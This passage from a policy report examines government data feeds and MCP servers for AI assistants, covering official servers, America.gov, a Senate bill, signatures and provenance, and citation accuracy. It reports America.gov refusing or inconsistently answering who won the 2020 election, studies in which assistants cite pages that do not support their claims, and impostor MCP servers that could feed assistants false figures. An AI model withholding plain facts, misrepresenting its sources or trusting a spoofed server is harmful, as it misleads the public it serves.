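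This evidence is biased because the table includes only standards that became well known. A format that no large company adopted would leave few records, so the table can't show how often that happens or whether a standard could have spread through many small users instead.

Standards also seem more likely to be adopted when they benefit the publisher, although most of the evidence comes from organisations that promoted them. A transit agency that appears in Google Maps may gain riders, and an election office may take fewer calls. The benefit of a federal inventory is much less immediate for the people who compile it. An agency considering a feed for AI assistants should probably look for savings such as fewer phone calls about fees and deadlines, rather than more visits to its website, since better answers from assistants may reduce those visits.

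Keeping a format small and stable seems to matter less for adoption than it first appears. CAP has kept the same version since 2010, yet only a third of weather services share alerts consistently. ClaimReview is even simpler, but that didn't protect it, while GTFS continues to thrive as it gains features. A simple format is easier to start using, but the permissive parts of CAP suggest that clear rules for filling in the fields matter at least as much.

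In several of these cases, money mattered more for producing the data than for maintaining the specification. California paid to create feeds for agencies that lacked them, and Democracy Works converts the data for election offices. African weather services had free software and training, but few shared alerts regularly. Steady funding for staff, which European services have, might have helped, but WMO's figures can't isolate its effect because Europe also had MeteoAlarm and started earlier.

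There are only six cases, and several depended on the same company, so they can't show that any of the four conditions is necessary. The combination of an early large user and lasting support for the publishers fits the cases best.

### When one company can withdraw

GTFS and ClaimReview both started with Google as their most important user. If Google stopped showing timetables, riders could turn to other apps that read the same GTFS feeds, but no other search engine of comparable reach was showing fact-check labels when Google removed them. Transit agencies also need their timetables to run their services.

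The two closures differed in what users lost. Fact-checkers kept their articles and tags, which another company could start using immediately. Developers who relied on the Representatives API lost the data as well as the connection, because they had never had a free copy of the full list. They had a year's notice to look for a replacement, but often had to get it from a vendor.

Google has continued to remove features from Search. In November 2025 it told Search Engine Roundtable that these would include the status of local bike-share stations (*Google Drops Support For More Structured Data Types & Search Features*, 2025). It said of the removals in general that people didn't use the features much and that they added little value. Such decisions are reasonable for a company that wants a simpler product, but they can leave a public body with a feed built for an audience it no longer has.

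Public bodies can limit the damage by hosting the data at their own web address, letting anyone use it, and avoiding exclusive deals like those that New York's transit agencies made with Google. An open protocol such as MCP also helps, but being open did not protect ClaimReview.

The Voting Information Project is still vulnerable because it reaches the public mainly through an API that Google could close. If Google did, the states would keep their data and Democracy Works would keep the staff and methods to process it, but apps that depend on the API would need another source. Democracy Works' agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic could reduce the project's reliance on Google if the companies' assistants use the data when voters ask.

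## Which governments publish feeds for AI systems now, and who maintains them?

By late 2026, public bodies in the United States, India and France had published MCP servers. The main assistants can connect to them, but users generally have to find and add each server themselves. The US government has also launched its own assistant, America.gov, which answers from official sources.

The servers depend less on a single company than many earlier civic data services did. According to FedScoop, Anthropic donated MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, an offshoot of the non-profit Linux Foundation, in December 2025, and ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot have adopted it. If one developer dropped MCP, the servers would still work with other assistants.

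### The official servers

| Publisher | Public since | Coverage | Tools | How a user connects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Census Bureau | September 2025 or earlier | Part of the bureau's statistics | Data retrieval and lookup of area codes | Downloads the code and runs it |
| data.gouv.fr, France | Probably around the end of 2025 | National open data catalogue | 10 | Pastes in a web address |
| US Government Publishing Office | January 2026 | Laws, congressional documents, federal notices | Basic search and retrieval | Follows instructions on GitHub |
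| Statistics ministry, India | 6 February 2026 | Seven data products at launch | 4 | Pastes in a web address |
| Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis | October 2026 | Economic statistics in its FRED database | 5 | Adds it from a directory or by address, then signs in |

The Census Bureau's server requires the most work from its users. MCP Market's *U.S. Census Bureau Data API*, a directory entry from September 2025, describes a server that searches the bureau's data using a local database, which users have to run alongside it. It also looks up FIPS codes, the numbers that identify American states, counties and other areas, so the model doesn't have to guess them.

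In early 2026 the server did not yet cover all of the bureau's data. Luke Keller, the bureau's innovation chief, said the plan was to start small and expand where there was demand. But in April another directory entry, SkillsIndex's *us-census-bureau-data-api-mcp*, labelled the project stale and recorded that its public code had not changed for six months. This is weak evidence of neglect, because staff may have been working on an unreleased version.

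The Government Publishing Office (GPO) runs GovInfo, an online archive of federal publications. GPO's server gives AI assistants access to the same documents, including statutes and the Federal Register, the government's daily journal of rules and notices. GPO's *AI Agents Meet Federal Data* describes the first release as a public preview. The office asks developers for feedback and expects the server to be useful to legal researchers, policy analysts and people who check compliance with regulations.

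GPO also promises that the server will return the same response to any model that makes the same request. Two assistants could still give different answers, since they may request different things or explain the same result differently. Even if a statute fetched from GovInfo is authentic and up to date, an assistant's explanation can miss an exception in another section.

India's Ministry of Statistics and Programme Implementation (MoSPI) launched its server as a beta (test) version. AI assistants connect to it at a web address the ministry hosts and use its four tools to get from a list of datasets to the figures. MoSPI shows online whether the server is running, but not how many people use it. It takes reports of problems through GitHub, a site where developers share code.

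The French server covers data.gouv.fr, the national open data platform. Mintlify, which hosts software documentation, lists ten tools for the server in three groups: tools that search and read data files, tools that work with outside APIs in the catalogue, and one that reports how often people visit or download each dataset. Those figures might help an assistant choose between two datasets with similar titles, although the more popular one isn't necessarily more accurate or up to date.

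A server for a whole catalogue covers far more subjects than one for a single agency, but it passes on inconsistencies in how the datasets are described and organised. Britain's National Data Library prototype had this problem with crime statistics. A statistics office can fix its own labels, but the staff of a national catalogue may have to persuade hundreds of publishers to fix theirs.

### What the FRED connector does

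The newest of the five servers, and one of the easiest to use, is for FRED, a free database of economic statistics. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, one of the 12 regional banks in the US central banking system, has run FRED since 1991 and announced the server on 4 October 2026 in *Connect your AI assistant to FRED* (2026).

When a user asks for the current rate of inflation, the assistant first uses one tool to search for a suitable series, a set of measurements of the same thing over time, according to the St. Louis Fed's *FRED MCP Connector*. The results list each series' units, frequency, source and notes, and whether it is adjusted for seasonal patterns. These details matter because FRED holds several measures of prices. A second tool provides more detail about the chosen series, and a third retrieves the figures. The other two tools create download links and interactive graphs.

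The consumer price index shows the level of prices relative to a base period, and inflation is the change in that index, usually over a year. If the index was 320 a year ago and is 329.6 now, prices have risen by 3%. A model might report 329.6 as the inflation rate, or make a less obvious error by comparing the wrong two months. FRED's server can calculate and return the yearly change, so the model only has to select the right option.

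The documentation also warns that a figure's date is the period it measures, not when it was published. ChatGPT and Gemini often missed a similar distinction in the US pilot study. Another note explains that a full stop in place of a number means the value is missing, not zero.

These details could prevent many mistakes, but the Federal Reserve has promised more than a server can guarantee. Christopher Waller, a Federal Reserve governor, said the new protocol would ensure that AI agents interpret and source the bank's data accurately (Campbell, 2026, *Fed adapting data tools for AI bots*). The server can supply the right series with good notes, but it can't make the model use them, and someone who asks whether wages are "keeping up" may still get a comparison that doesn't suit their question.

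### Other public bodies and Google

The World Bank has an example server. Britain's National Data Library prototype was not a government service. The European Union's rule on high-value datasets requires APIs but not MCP servers, though developers could build MCP servers on top of those APIs.

Companies also distribute official statistics. *Introducing the Data Commons Model Context Protocol (MCP) Server* (Shah, 2025) announced a server for Data Commons, Google's collection of linked public datasets. Google released it in September 2025, before most of the official servers, and hopes that real statistics will lead models to invent fewer facts. One connection to Data Commons can replace many connections to separate agencies. But Google decides which datasets to include and how to combine them, and when an agency corrects a figure, the server can't return the correction until it reaches Google's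 copy.

### Few public figures on use

The available numbers mostly measure developers' interest. On GitHub, developers can bookmark a project with a star or make a copy of its code, called a fork. The Census server had 3 stars in September 2025, and 52 stars and 18 forks by April 2026. The French server had 1,602 stars and 142 forks when it was about 11 months old, according to code.gouv.fr's *datagouv-mcp*, an entry in the French government's index of public code.

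The French project has attracted more attention, but a GitHub star may come from someone who never used the server, and people can use a hosted server without visiting GitHub. A better measure would be the number of questions for which an assistant retrieved data, and the share of those in which it found what the user wanted. Publishers can count requests to the servers they host, but it is harder for them to learn whether an answer was right, because it appears in another company's app.

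### Between the server and the user

Connecting a server takes anywhere from a minute to an afternoon. To add the French server to Le Chat, an assistant from the French company Mistral, users open the connectors menu, choose to add a custom connector, name it and paste in the address. These instructions, which Glama reproduces, also apply to the free version of Le Chat. Users do not need to sign in.

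FRED appears in Claude's directory of connectors, so Claude users can find it without knowing its address. Users of other assistants may have to add it by hand. Everyone must then create one free account with the St. Louis Fed, accept its terms and authorise each assistant they want to use with FRED.

These obstacles are small for an economist who looks up statistics every week, but much larger for someone who wants one fact and would first have to know that FRED exists and that an assistant can connect to it. The people most likely to install an official feed are therefore those who already know where to find the data.

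Other developers have made census data easier to reach than the bureau has. MCPBundles' *Connect US Census Bureau to any MCP client in minutes* advertises a hosted server that covers more than 1,700 datasets and works with Claude and ChatGPT, among others. The company says it is not affiliated with the bureau. Socket's *@cyanheads/census-mcp-server* describes one developer's free alternative, which had about 1,200 downloads a week in August 2026 and also offers a public web address. Some of those downloads may be automated, so they don't show how many people use it.

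These services may work well, but users have to trust an extra party with their questions and with translating each request. A user who sees "Census Bureau" in an assistant's list of connectors may also assume the bureau made the connector. The General Services Administration (GSA), which provides shared services to federal agencies, keeps a public collection of servers for government data. In early 2026 the collection listed only the Census server.

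An AI company could remove these steps by building a feed into its assistant. None of the five publishers describes such an arrangement, and their instructions all start with the user or a developer making the connection. The nearest examples are OpenAI's and Anthropic's partnerships with Democracy Works. A company might use an official feed without announcing it, but for now, if someone opens a new account and asks about unemployment in India, the answer probably won't come from the ministry's server.

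If a company built in every feed, the model would have to choose from a very long list of tools, and the company would have to deal with outages and changes at many agencies. The company could instead include a few feeds that answer common questions, or let the assistant search a directory and suggest a connection when a question calls for one. With a directory, the user would still have to approve the connection but would no longer need to know in advance that the feed existed.

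### America.gov

A government can avoid the problem of connections by running the assistant itself. President Trump launched America.gov on 29 September 2026 as a single place to ask about federal services. According to *The US government now has an AI chatbot* (Oberoi, 2026), the site draws on more than 29,000 official sources and has Google as a technology partner. People can ask about benefits, fees, deadlines and eligibility without creating an account. They can also speak their questions in English, Spanish or French, and upload agency letters as PDFs.

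The site answers with links to its sources and advises people to double-check important information. It can't yet submit applications, but the government plans to add forms, applications and renewals in 2027, including those for passports and enrolment in Medicare, the public health insurance programme mainly for older people.

Legum (2026) reports in *Watch Trump's new chatbot debunk his lies* that America.gov uses Google's Gemini and SpaceXAI's Grok. At launch it had no connection to the agencies' own services, but Trump signed an executive order that requires agencies to help integrate them. If agencies opened some of these connections to other assistants, the same work could support both America.gov and those assistants. Personal records would have to stay private, but agencies could share information such as fees and eligibility rules.

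Nobody seems to have published a systematic test of the site's accuracy. TechRadar's *I tried America.gov, the new AI-powered front door to the US government*, published the day after the launch, found the site useful but questioned whether to trust it with more. Results like those the British government published for GOV.UK Chat would be more informative than a review, particularly if they covered questions with conditions and exceptions.

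Journalists mostly tested the site on politics. On the first day, it answered that Joe Biden won the 2020 election, which Trump falsely claims to have won. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the next morning it refused to answer the same question for some users. Lotz was told that the site did not provide "political commentary, including election results", while a colleague in Arkansas was still told that Biden had won, by 306 electoral votes to 232. By the time Lotz published her article that afternoon, the site was answering her again. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) reports that the site stopped answering certain political questions but continued to contradict some of Trump's other claims.

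The cause is unclear. David Nesting, a former deputy chief information officer at the federal personnel office, told Lotz that such questions might be near the boundary of what the model treats as political. Small random variations could then determine whether it answers. Gemini and Grok might also treat the questions differently, and the site may reuse a stored answer for up to two hours. Rumman Chowdhury, who directs the Independent AI Evaluation Foundation, agreed that chance could be responsible but said the site's restrictions might also be steering answers towards what the president or his party wants.

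Outsiders could not easily settle the matter because the government had not published the models' instructions and restrictions. GSA did not immediately answer Lotz's questions about them. The White House replied only that it would keep updating the site to provide accurate and reliable information.

Better data would not have prevented these refusals, because the electoral vote count is an official record and the site had stated it correctly the day before. On America.gov, the government controls both the record and how the assistant answers, whereas with a feed it controls only the record and the company that makes the assistant decides how to answer. AI companies may hide their instructions too, but people can put the same question to several assistants that use the same feed and compare the answers.

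America.gov can give users different answers to the same factual question on the same day. This happened with a few politically sensitive questions, which are weak evidence of how well the site handles passport renewals or Social Security claims. Inconsistent answers about a filing deadline would be a serious fault, though, and the consequences will grow once people can submit forms through the site.

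### Staff, money and automated traffic

A published server needs ongoing maintenance. When a dataset gains a column or changes its definitions, someone has to check that the tools still return the right values. The protocol also changes, and since its July 2026 revision, teams with older servers have had to either update them or rely on assistants to keep supporting the earlier version.

This work often falls to data teams that already have other duties, such as compiling the inventories that US agencies had to publish in September 2026. FedScoop cites a 2025 Data Foundation survey of federal chief data officers as evidence that upheaval in the federal workforce has reached these teams. Staff changes matter because a feed's accuracy depends in large part on people who know the data. If the person who knows a dataset's quirks leaves without writing them down, a replacement can keep the server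 running without noticing that it returns the wrong figures.

Public figures for the cost of a server are hard to find. The code can be short when a good API already exists, and a small team built both servers for the US pilot. The larger costs probably come later, from hosting, security, user support and repeated testing. The Census Bureau avoids some of these costs by having users run the software themselves, but this keeps most people from using it. India's ministry and the St. Louis Fed pay for hosting.

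In *The Fed's 35-year open data bet* (Hart 2026), Nick Hart, who leads the Data Foundation, presents FRED as a model for every agency that publishes data and notes that half of FRED's "friends" are now computers. His advice on design is sensible, but few agencies have spent 35 years organising their data for outside users, and the Federal Reserve pays for its work from its own income rather than from annual funding by Congress. A small agency may do better to supply its data to a shared server than to run its own.

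Automated traffic is also growing outside FRED. Bots now outnumber people online (Wong and Ma, 2026, *Bots outnumber humans online*). *AI traffic is fundamentally changing how the Internet operates* (Hale, 2026) describes data in which AI traffic was growing 6.5 times as fast as human traffic and straining the systems that host websites. Both reports cover the web as a whole, so they don't show how much government sites have to spend on the extra load.

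MCP could raise or lower that load. One question to India's server may take four requests, and an assistant that makes a mistake will send more. But an agent that requests a number directly uses far less capacity than one that opens page after page to find it. Publishers can also reduce the load by briefly storing replies to common requests.

The St. Louis Fed requires an account, which makes it easier to see who is using a server heavily and to limit excessive requests. The French server is easier to connect because it doesn't require one. For public facts such as fees and deadlines, open access with a limit on requests is probably the better compromise, since each extra step will put off some of the people the feed is for.

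### The proposed AI-Ready Data Act

The *Artificial Intelligence-Ready Data Act* (S. 4098), a bill in the U.S. Senate, would require federal agencies to prepare their open data for AI. Senators Ted Budd, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, introduced it on 16 March 2026, and the Senate referred it to the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation.

The bill would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, one year from enactment to publish standards and guidelines. NIST would first have to let the public comment for at least 60 days, and afterward it would have to consider revisions at least every two years. The president, acting through the White House science office, would then order every federal agency to adopt the standards. Agencies could adapt them to their own work if their data remained compatible with other agencies' systems.

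The standards would require open data to be, as far as practicable, accurate on the day of publication, readable by people and software, and secure. NIST would define "AI-ready" based on AI developers' needs and comments from people who work with AI. It would also recommend good practice for metadata and documentation, and ways to measure whether agencies' efforts were working. A separate section would require the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration to prepare its data for AI weather forecasting and to brief Congress on its progress every year for five years.

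The bill would help AI developers more than people who use AI models to answer questions. It refers repeatedly to AI development, including training, and requires agencies to make data available by download, web scraping or another practical method. It does not mention APIs or MCP, so an agency might comply by posting a well-documented file, even if no assistant could query it directly.

Accuracy on the day of publication is also a weak requirement for facts that change. A table of fees could meet that requirement in January and be wrong in April. NIST could recommend update schedules and end dates as part of good data management, but the bill doesn't tell it to. The bill also doesn't authorise any money for the work, which would fall partly on teams that are still completing their inventories.

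Even if the bill became law in December 2026, NIST could take until December 2027 to publish the standards, and the bill sets no deadline for agencies to finish applying them. If Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

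## How can anyone check that an answer matches the official source?

Suppose an assistant answers that a standard adult British passport costs £102 and cites the Home Office. To verify this, a user has to establish that the figure came from the Home Office, that nobody changed it on the way, and that the assistant reported it faithfully. Proven technology can establish origin and detect changes, at least for whole files. Checking whether the assistant reported its source faithfully is harder, and recent studies have found many answers that contain claims not found in the pages they cite.

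### Where the data came from

The simplest evidence of origin is the web address. Only US government organisations can register a .gov address, and the British government controls gov.uk in a similar way. When a browser connects to a site over HTTPS, the web's secure protocol, the site presents a certificate as evidence that it controls the address. Encryption then stops anyone in between from altering the page unnoticed. These checks are enough to tell the real GOV.UK page of passport fees from the unrelated one with the same title that still lists £72.50.

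Some official bodies use ordinary web addresses, though, such as the .org site where the St. Louis Fed publishes FRED. Agencies also put software on GitHub, where anyone can open an account, so the safest way to find an official MCP server is to follow a link from the agency's own website.

A web address also identifies only the site the assistant connects to. If a company downloads the passport fee, stores it and passes it to an assistant, the assistant has a secure connection to the company but no direct evidence of what the Home Office published.

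### Hashes and signatures

A *cryptographic hash* lets people check a copy of a file, wherever they got it. The hash is a short string of fixed length calculated from the file's contents. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, always produces 64 characters, whatever the file's size. Changing a single digit in the file produces a completely different hash, and there is no known practical way to make another file with the same hash. If a publisher posts a file's hash, anyone with a copy can repeat the calculation and compare the results.

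But someone who can replace the file on the publisher's website can probably replace the hash as well. A *digital signature* solves this with a pair of linked numbers called keys. The publisher keeps the private key secret and uses it to sign. Anyone can use the public key to check a signature, but not to make one.

The example below uses RSA, a common signature method, to sign a record of the passport fee. The numbers are tiny so the arithmetic is easy to follow. The record contains only the amount, 102.00, and the date the fee took effect, 2026-04-08.

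1. **Hash the record.** This toy hash adds up all the digits in the amount and the date, which gives 25.
2. **Sign the hash.** The private key is 7, and both keys work with the number 33. The publisher raises 25 to the power of 7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 31. This is the signature.
3. **Publish.** The publisher releases the record with its signature, 31, and the public key, 3.
4. **Check.** A reader adds up the digits and gets 25. The reader then raises 31 to the power of 3, which is 29,791, and divides by 33. The remainder is also 25, so the signature matches the record.

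If someone changed the fee to £103.00, the digits would add up to 26 and the check would fail. A change to £120.00 would pass because the digits would still add up to 25, so real systems use functions like SHA-256 instead. Anyone can factor 33 into 3 × 11 and work out the private key, so real keys are hundreds of digits long, which is meant to make factoring impractical.

The reader still needs to know that the public key belongs to the Home Office and not to an impostor. A *digital certificate* links the key to its holder. It names the holder, contains the public key and states how long the certificate is valid, according to a policy from the US Government Publishing Office (GPO, 2020). An organisation called a certification authority issues and signs the certificate.

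### Signed documents on GovInfo

For years, GPO has put digital signatures on documents in GovInfo, its online archive. Its policy requires a signature from the Superintendent of Documents on every PDF, hashes or similar check values for all content, and metadata that record each document's chain of custody.

A reader who opens a signed PDF from the US Government Publishing Office (GPO) in Adobe's software can click an eagle seal to see who signed it and whether anyone has changed it since. A yellow warning icon appears if someone has. The signature attests that the document "has not been altered since it was disseminated by GPO". But many browsers open PDFs without Adobe's software and may skip the check.

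The seal is only a picture. GPO explains that people who want to annotate a signed document can print it to a new PDF, which still displays the seal but has no signature. Text copied from the document has no signature either.

This is a serious limitation for AI assistants because they work with text. When an assistant quotes one section of a signed statute, the signature no longer protects the quoted words. GPO's MCP server draws on the same archive, but GPO does not mention signatures in its announcement of the server. It does warn that a model may take further steps that the user needs to review.

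A feed could keep the protection by signing each record separately. The assistant's app could then check the signature before the model reads the record, and show the user the signed original next to the answer. This would be practical for fees and deadlines but harder for statistics, where an answer may combine thousands of rows. For those, a publisher could sign each reply as a whole.

### What the law requires of online statutes

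The Uniform Law Commission's *Uniform Electronic Legal Material Act* (2011) is a model law that American states can adopt. It covers state constitutions, statutes and agency rules, and states can add other material, such as court decisions. If a state makes an online version official, or publishes the material only online, it must give users a way to check that their copy matches the official one. It must also preserve the material and keep it available to the public.

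States can choose their own authentication technology. By 2011 Utah was using hashes for its administrative code, and Delaware was using digital signatures for its administrative rules. Courts presume that an authenticated copy is accurate, as they do for a printed law book. Anyone who disputes a copy has to prove that it probably isn't authentic.

The American Association of Law Libraries' *UELMA Enactments* lists 22 states, the District of Columbia and the US Virgin Islands as having adopted the act. Thirteen of the 24 jurisdictions expected no effect on their budgets. Utah expected to pay $178,000 at the start and $45,000 a year afterwards, and Ohio thought a new contract would probably cost more than $100,000 a year.

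Montana, which is missing from the list, has also adopted the act. Its version applies to official material first published online on or after 1 October 2025, according to the Montana Code Annotated's *Applicability* (2025). Coles (2025) told legislators in *HB 111, Uniform Electronic Material Act, Implementation Update* that the state was still looking for a vendor to do the work almost four weeks after that date.

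The act shows that authentication is affordable for many governments, but its presumption of accuracy covers copies. It presumably wouldn't apply to an assistant's summary of a statute.

### Recording the steps in between

Data often change for legitimate reasons before they reach a user. For example, a department may copy a fee from regulations into a table, or a statistics office may adjust a figure for seasonal variation. A hash of the final file doesn't show these changes, so publishers also need a record of provenance.

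PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013, provides a common vocabulary for such records. It describes *entities*, such as a document or dataset; *activities*, which use or produce entities; and *agents*, the people, organisations or software responsible. For the passport fee, the regulations and the published record are entities, the copying of the amount is an activity, and the Home Office is an agent. A PROV description would show that the copying used the regulations and generated the published record, and that the record derives from the regulations.

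The same PROV vocabulary could cover the last step. An assistant's query is an activity that uses the fee record, and the answer is an entity derived from that record. An auditor could then follow the chain from the answer back to the regulations. But anyone can write a false history in PROV, so readers still need a signature to know who vouches for it.

### What a signature cannot show

A signature can't show that the content is true. If a clerk at the Home Office typed £120 instead of £102 and the department signed the record, it would still pass every check. So would a signed population estimate based on a poor survey, or signed health advice that most experts reject. GPO's policy defines "official" as approved by someone with authority, which doesn't guarantee accuracy.

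A signature doesn't show that a record is current. A signed record of the old £94.50 fee would still be authentic after the fee rose. The record needs dates or a version history, and the software has to check them.

### Unofficial servers for official data

Anyone can build an MCP server on top of a public API. Mendoza and colleagues found several unofficial servers for Census data and one for federal spending data, any of which could contain errors or leave out important context.

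GovInfo also has unofficial servers, and some are labeled as such. The maker of one server listed by Glama says that it isn't the government's, links to the official one, and gives a sensible reason for building another, which is to make every part of GovInfo's API available. Another Glama entry, for a service that connects assistants to more than 1,850 data sources, describes its GovInfo connection as independent and unofficial.

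These labels help the person who installs the server, but they may not help someone who later reads the assistant's answer, because the answer can cite GovInfo without mentioning the server that retrieved the information.

Impersonation is a more serious risk. Mendoza and colleagues warn that an attacker could give a server a similar name and description to a trusted one, so that assistants send it their requests. The fake server could then return false figures or collect what people ask. Government web addresses and links from agency websites offer some protection. An official list of approved servers would also help, but somebody would have to vet them.

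Signed records would make it less important who runs the server. If the Census Bureau signed its figures, an unofficial server could pass them on and the assistant's app could still detect any change. The server could return a genuine figure for the wrong county or year, so the app would also have to check that the county and year in the signed record match the question.

### Do citations support the answers?

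Most assistants that search the web link to their sources, so in theory a reader can open the links and check the answer. Several studies have done this on a large scale, usually by using another language model to check the answers and having people review a sample of its decisions.

The best evidence is on Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above search results. For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) collected 7,583 of them in March and April 2026 by searching for trending topics. They split the summaries into claims and compared 98,020 of these with the full text of the cited pages. The pages supported 89% of the claims. Another 7.0% did not appear in any cited page, 2.7% contradicted a cited page, and for the remaining 1.4% the sources disagreed with each other.

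The true share of unsupported claims may be lower than 11%, because the researchers did not read cited social media posts and videos. If those posts and videos supported every doubtful claim in the summaries that cited them, the share would be about 5%.

A later study found much worse results for health questions. For *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) entered 3,611 health questions into Google in September 2026. After correcting for the judge's errors, they estimated that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements that had a citation. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The summary advised keeping the child awake, which none of the cited pages recommended.

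Some summaries cited no sources for readers to check. This happened for 17.6% of the questions that the researchers classed as high-risk, compared with 6.4% of the low-risk ones.

*Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, using conversations donated by 613 people and a separate test with 1,000 prompts. Depending on the platform and test, 30% to 46% of claims had support in the citation immediately after them. Other links in the same answer supported some of the rest. But on ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, 14% to 53% of claims had support only in search results that the answer did not cite. At least 15% to 20% had no support in anything the assistant had retrieved.

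The three studies used different tests, which probably explains much of the gap between their results.

| Study | What the judge compared | Share supported |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | Each claim with every page that the summary cited | 89% |
| Agnoli and colleagues | Each cited statement with its own citations | 57% |
| Amani and colleagues | Each claim with the citation right after it | 30–46% |

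Support was lower when the judge looked at fewer pages for each claim. The last study also counted claims with no citation. Xu and colleagues found support for almost 95% of health claims, although they had only 74 health summaries, so the subject alone can't explain the poor result for health. The medical questions in the later study were often long and detailed, which may have made them harder to answer from the pages Google found.

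Xu and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation, from 2025, of several models with web access, in which between 50% and 90% of the statements lacked full support from the sources.

Invented links are now rare, accounting for only 1% to 2% of cited addresses in a study by Amani and colleagues. A much more common problem is a link to a real page that doesn't contain the claim.

How often a model cites sources isn't a good guide to its accuracy. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) compared six models on questions about the news. Gemini 3 Pro cited sources least often, in 84.7% of its answers, but was right 93.7% of the time. GPT-5 cited sources in 97.8% of its answers and was right 85.0% of the time. Six models are too few to rule out a weak relationship between citation and accuracy.

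The evidence is mixed on whether well-supported answers are more accurate. Agnoli and colleagues graded the health summaries against criteria written by doctors and found no relationship between accuracy and support from the sources. A summary can correctly repeat a page that is wrong, or give correct advice that its sources don't mention. Amani and colleagues, however, found that claims in ChatGPT's answers scored 3.47 out of 5 for factual accuracy when the citation right after them supported them, compared with 2.84 when nothing in the search results did. A language model gave those scores, so the doctors' criteria are probably the better measure of accuracy. But Agnoli and colleagues applied those criteria to whole summaries, which could have hidden differences between individual claims.

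Xu and colleagues found that the quality of the cited sites and the share of supported claims were largely independent, so better sources did not reliably produce more faithful summaries. An official data feed should reduce the errors that come from bad pages, but it won't by itself stop an assistant from adding to the source or misreading it.

Their study also found that only 48% of claims in the climate category had support, mainly because many of the searches were for weather forecasts. Google appears to have taken the temperatures from a live data feed while citing ordinary weather pages, which had changed by the time the researchers read them. The answers may have been correct when Google gave them. An assistant that takes a number from a feed should therefore cite the data and the time it received them, instead of a page that will soon change.

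### From a number back to its row

A number from a feed is easier to check than a paragraph based on several web pages, because there is an exact value to compare it with. To allow that check, the assistant has to keep the details of its request and show them to the user as a receipt. For the question about sleep in Worcester County, Massachusetts, the receipt might look like this (the percentage, time and hash are invented):

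```text
Value shown:    35.0%
Dataset:        CDC PLACES, 2020 release
Query:          year = 2018, measure = SLEEP,
                county = Worcester, MA
Column:         crude percentage
Retrieved:      5 December 2026, 14:10 UTC
Hash of reply:  7be1...c904
```

A link that repeats the query on CDC's own site would let the user see the row without trusting the assistant. The receipt would also help the user catch mistakes that were common in the US pilot, such as the wrong survey year. If the answer is a total or an average, the user also needs to see the calculation. The Zurich assistant OGD4All already shows its code and data for this reason.

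Before the user sees an answer, a program could compare every number in it with the server's reply and flag any that don't match, without using a language model. This would catch a miscopied figure, but not a correctly copied figure for the wrong place or a rule reported without its exception.

Mendoza and colleagues write that a tester has to confirm that the model chose the right tool and entered the right values, that the server returned the right data, and that the model interpreted the data correctly. They did this by hand in the pilot and found it laborious, even with a few dozen questions, so they recommend automating as much of it as possible. Receipts would also help with this, because they would record most of these steps in a standard form.

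The Open Knowledge Foundation, a non-profit that promotes open data, is building a prototype that connects assistants to government data portals through MCP. It works with CKAN, the open-source software behind many national portals. People will be able to ask questions in ordinary language and trace the answers to the underlying datasets. The foundation is running pilots with the governments of Brazil and Uruguay in 2026.

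A successful pilot would be useful to many other countries that already run CKAN. But a link to a dataset is much less helpful than a link to a row, since a dataset may contain thousands of figures. The most useful thing Brazil and Uruguay could report is how often an ordinary user can trace an answer to the exact value it came from.

### AI citation registries

Another proposal is to add a new layer between governments and assistants. David Rau argues for this in two 2026 commentaries for Route Fifty, a news site that covers state and local government, *When publishing stops being the endpoint* and *When AI becomes the first interpreter, government needs a new information layer*. He argues that assistants confuse cities with counties and old notices with new ones because government pages rarely state their jurisdiction or date in a form software can read. Small communications teams can't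 be expected to fix this on every page they publish.

Rau proposes an "AI citation registry" that would turn agencies' announcements into structured records. Agencies would keep publishing as they do now. Each record would show who issued the information, where it applies, when the agency published or updated it, and how it relates to earlier statements.

In the audits of election information, assistants gave outdated rules and placed voters in the wrong district. Issuer, area and date are sensible fields, and a town with two communications staff may well need help to provide them.

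But a registry would add another step where errors can occur. If its operator misread a notice or missed a correction, the record would present the mistake as authoritative. Agencies would have to approve each record, as election offices do for the Voting Information Project, or sign it themselves. AI companies would also have to use the registry, and Rau does not explain why they would. An agency that can produce such records could publish them on its own website using existing metadata standards, which have fields for publisher, coverage and date.

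Rau also has a commercial interest in the idea. On the developer site Forem, he lists himself as managing director of Aigistry, which he describes as an "AI Citation Registry for Government Communications". Neither Route Fifty article mentions the company, nor do the author notes. Elsewhere, in *When AI Interprets Government Information Authority Must Be Defined Not Inferred*, Rau gives the company's "National AI Feed" as an example of how such records can work.

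His interest makes independent evidence more important, though it doesn't make the argument wrong, and neither article cites any test. GovLoop's *Why AI Systems Associate Citation Infrastructure With GovTech Business Value*, a post aimed at companies that sell technology to governments, offers as evidence only that several AI systems list similar benefits when asked about registries. That doesn't show that registries work, because the question is worded as if they have advantages, and the models may be repeating promotional articles.

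To test a registry properly, researchers could choose a group of towns, enter a random half of their notices, and ask several assistants about all the notices. If answers about the registered notices named the right authority and the current rule more often than answers about the rest, other towns would have a reason to pay for the service.

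## How long does a change take to reach the user, and can old versions be recovered?

The *update delay* is the time between a change in an official fact and an assistant giving the new answer. Some of the delay happens inside government and some comes from the copies that other organisations keep, so a feed can remove only part of it.

### One fee, five delays

Suppose a council raises the price of a parking permit from £80 to £90 on 1 April. A resident asks an AI assistant for the price, and the assistant searches the web and finds the permit in a national data catalogue. Suppose also that the new price reaches users eight days late.

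| Stage | What happens | New price available |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | Staff update the council's record a day late | 2 April |
| Catalogue refresh | The catalogue copies the council's data every Sunday | 5 April |
| Search index | The search engine revisits the catalogue page | 8 April |
| Stored copy | The assistant's company saved the old search result that morning and reuses it for a day | 9 April |
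| Choice to look again | In a chat that began in March, the assistant repeats £80 without checking | When it next searches |

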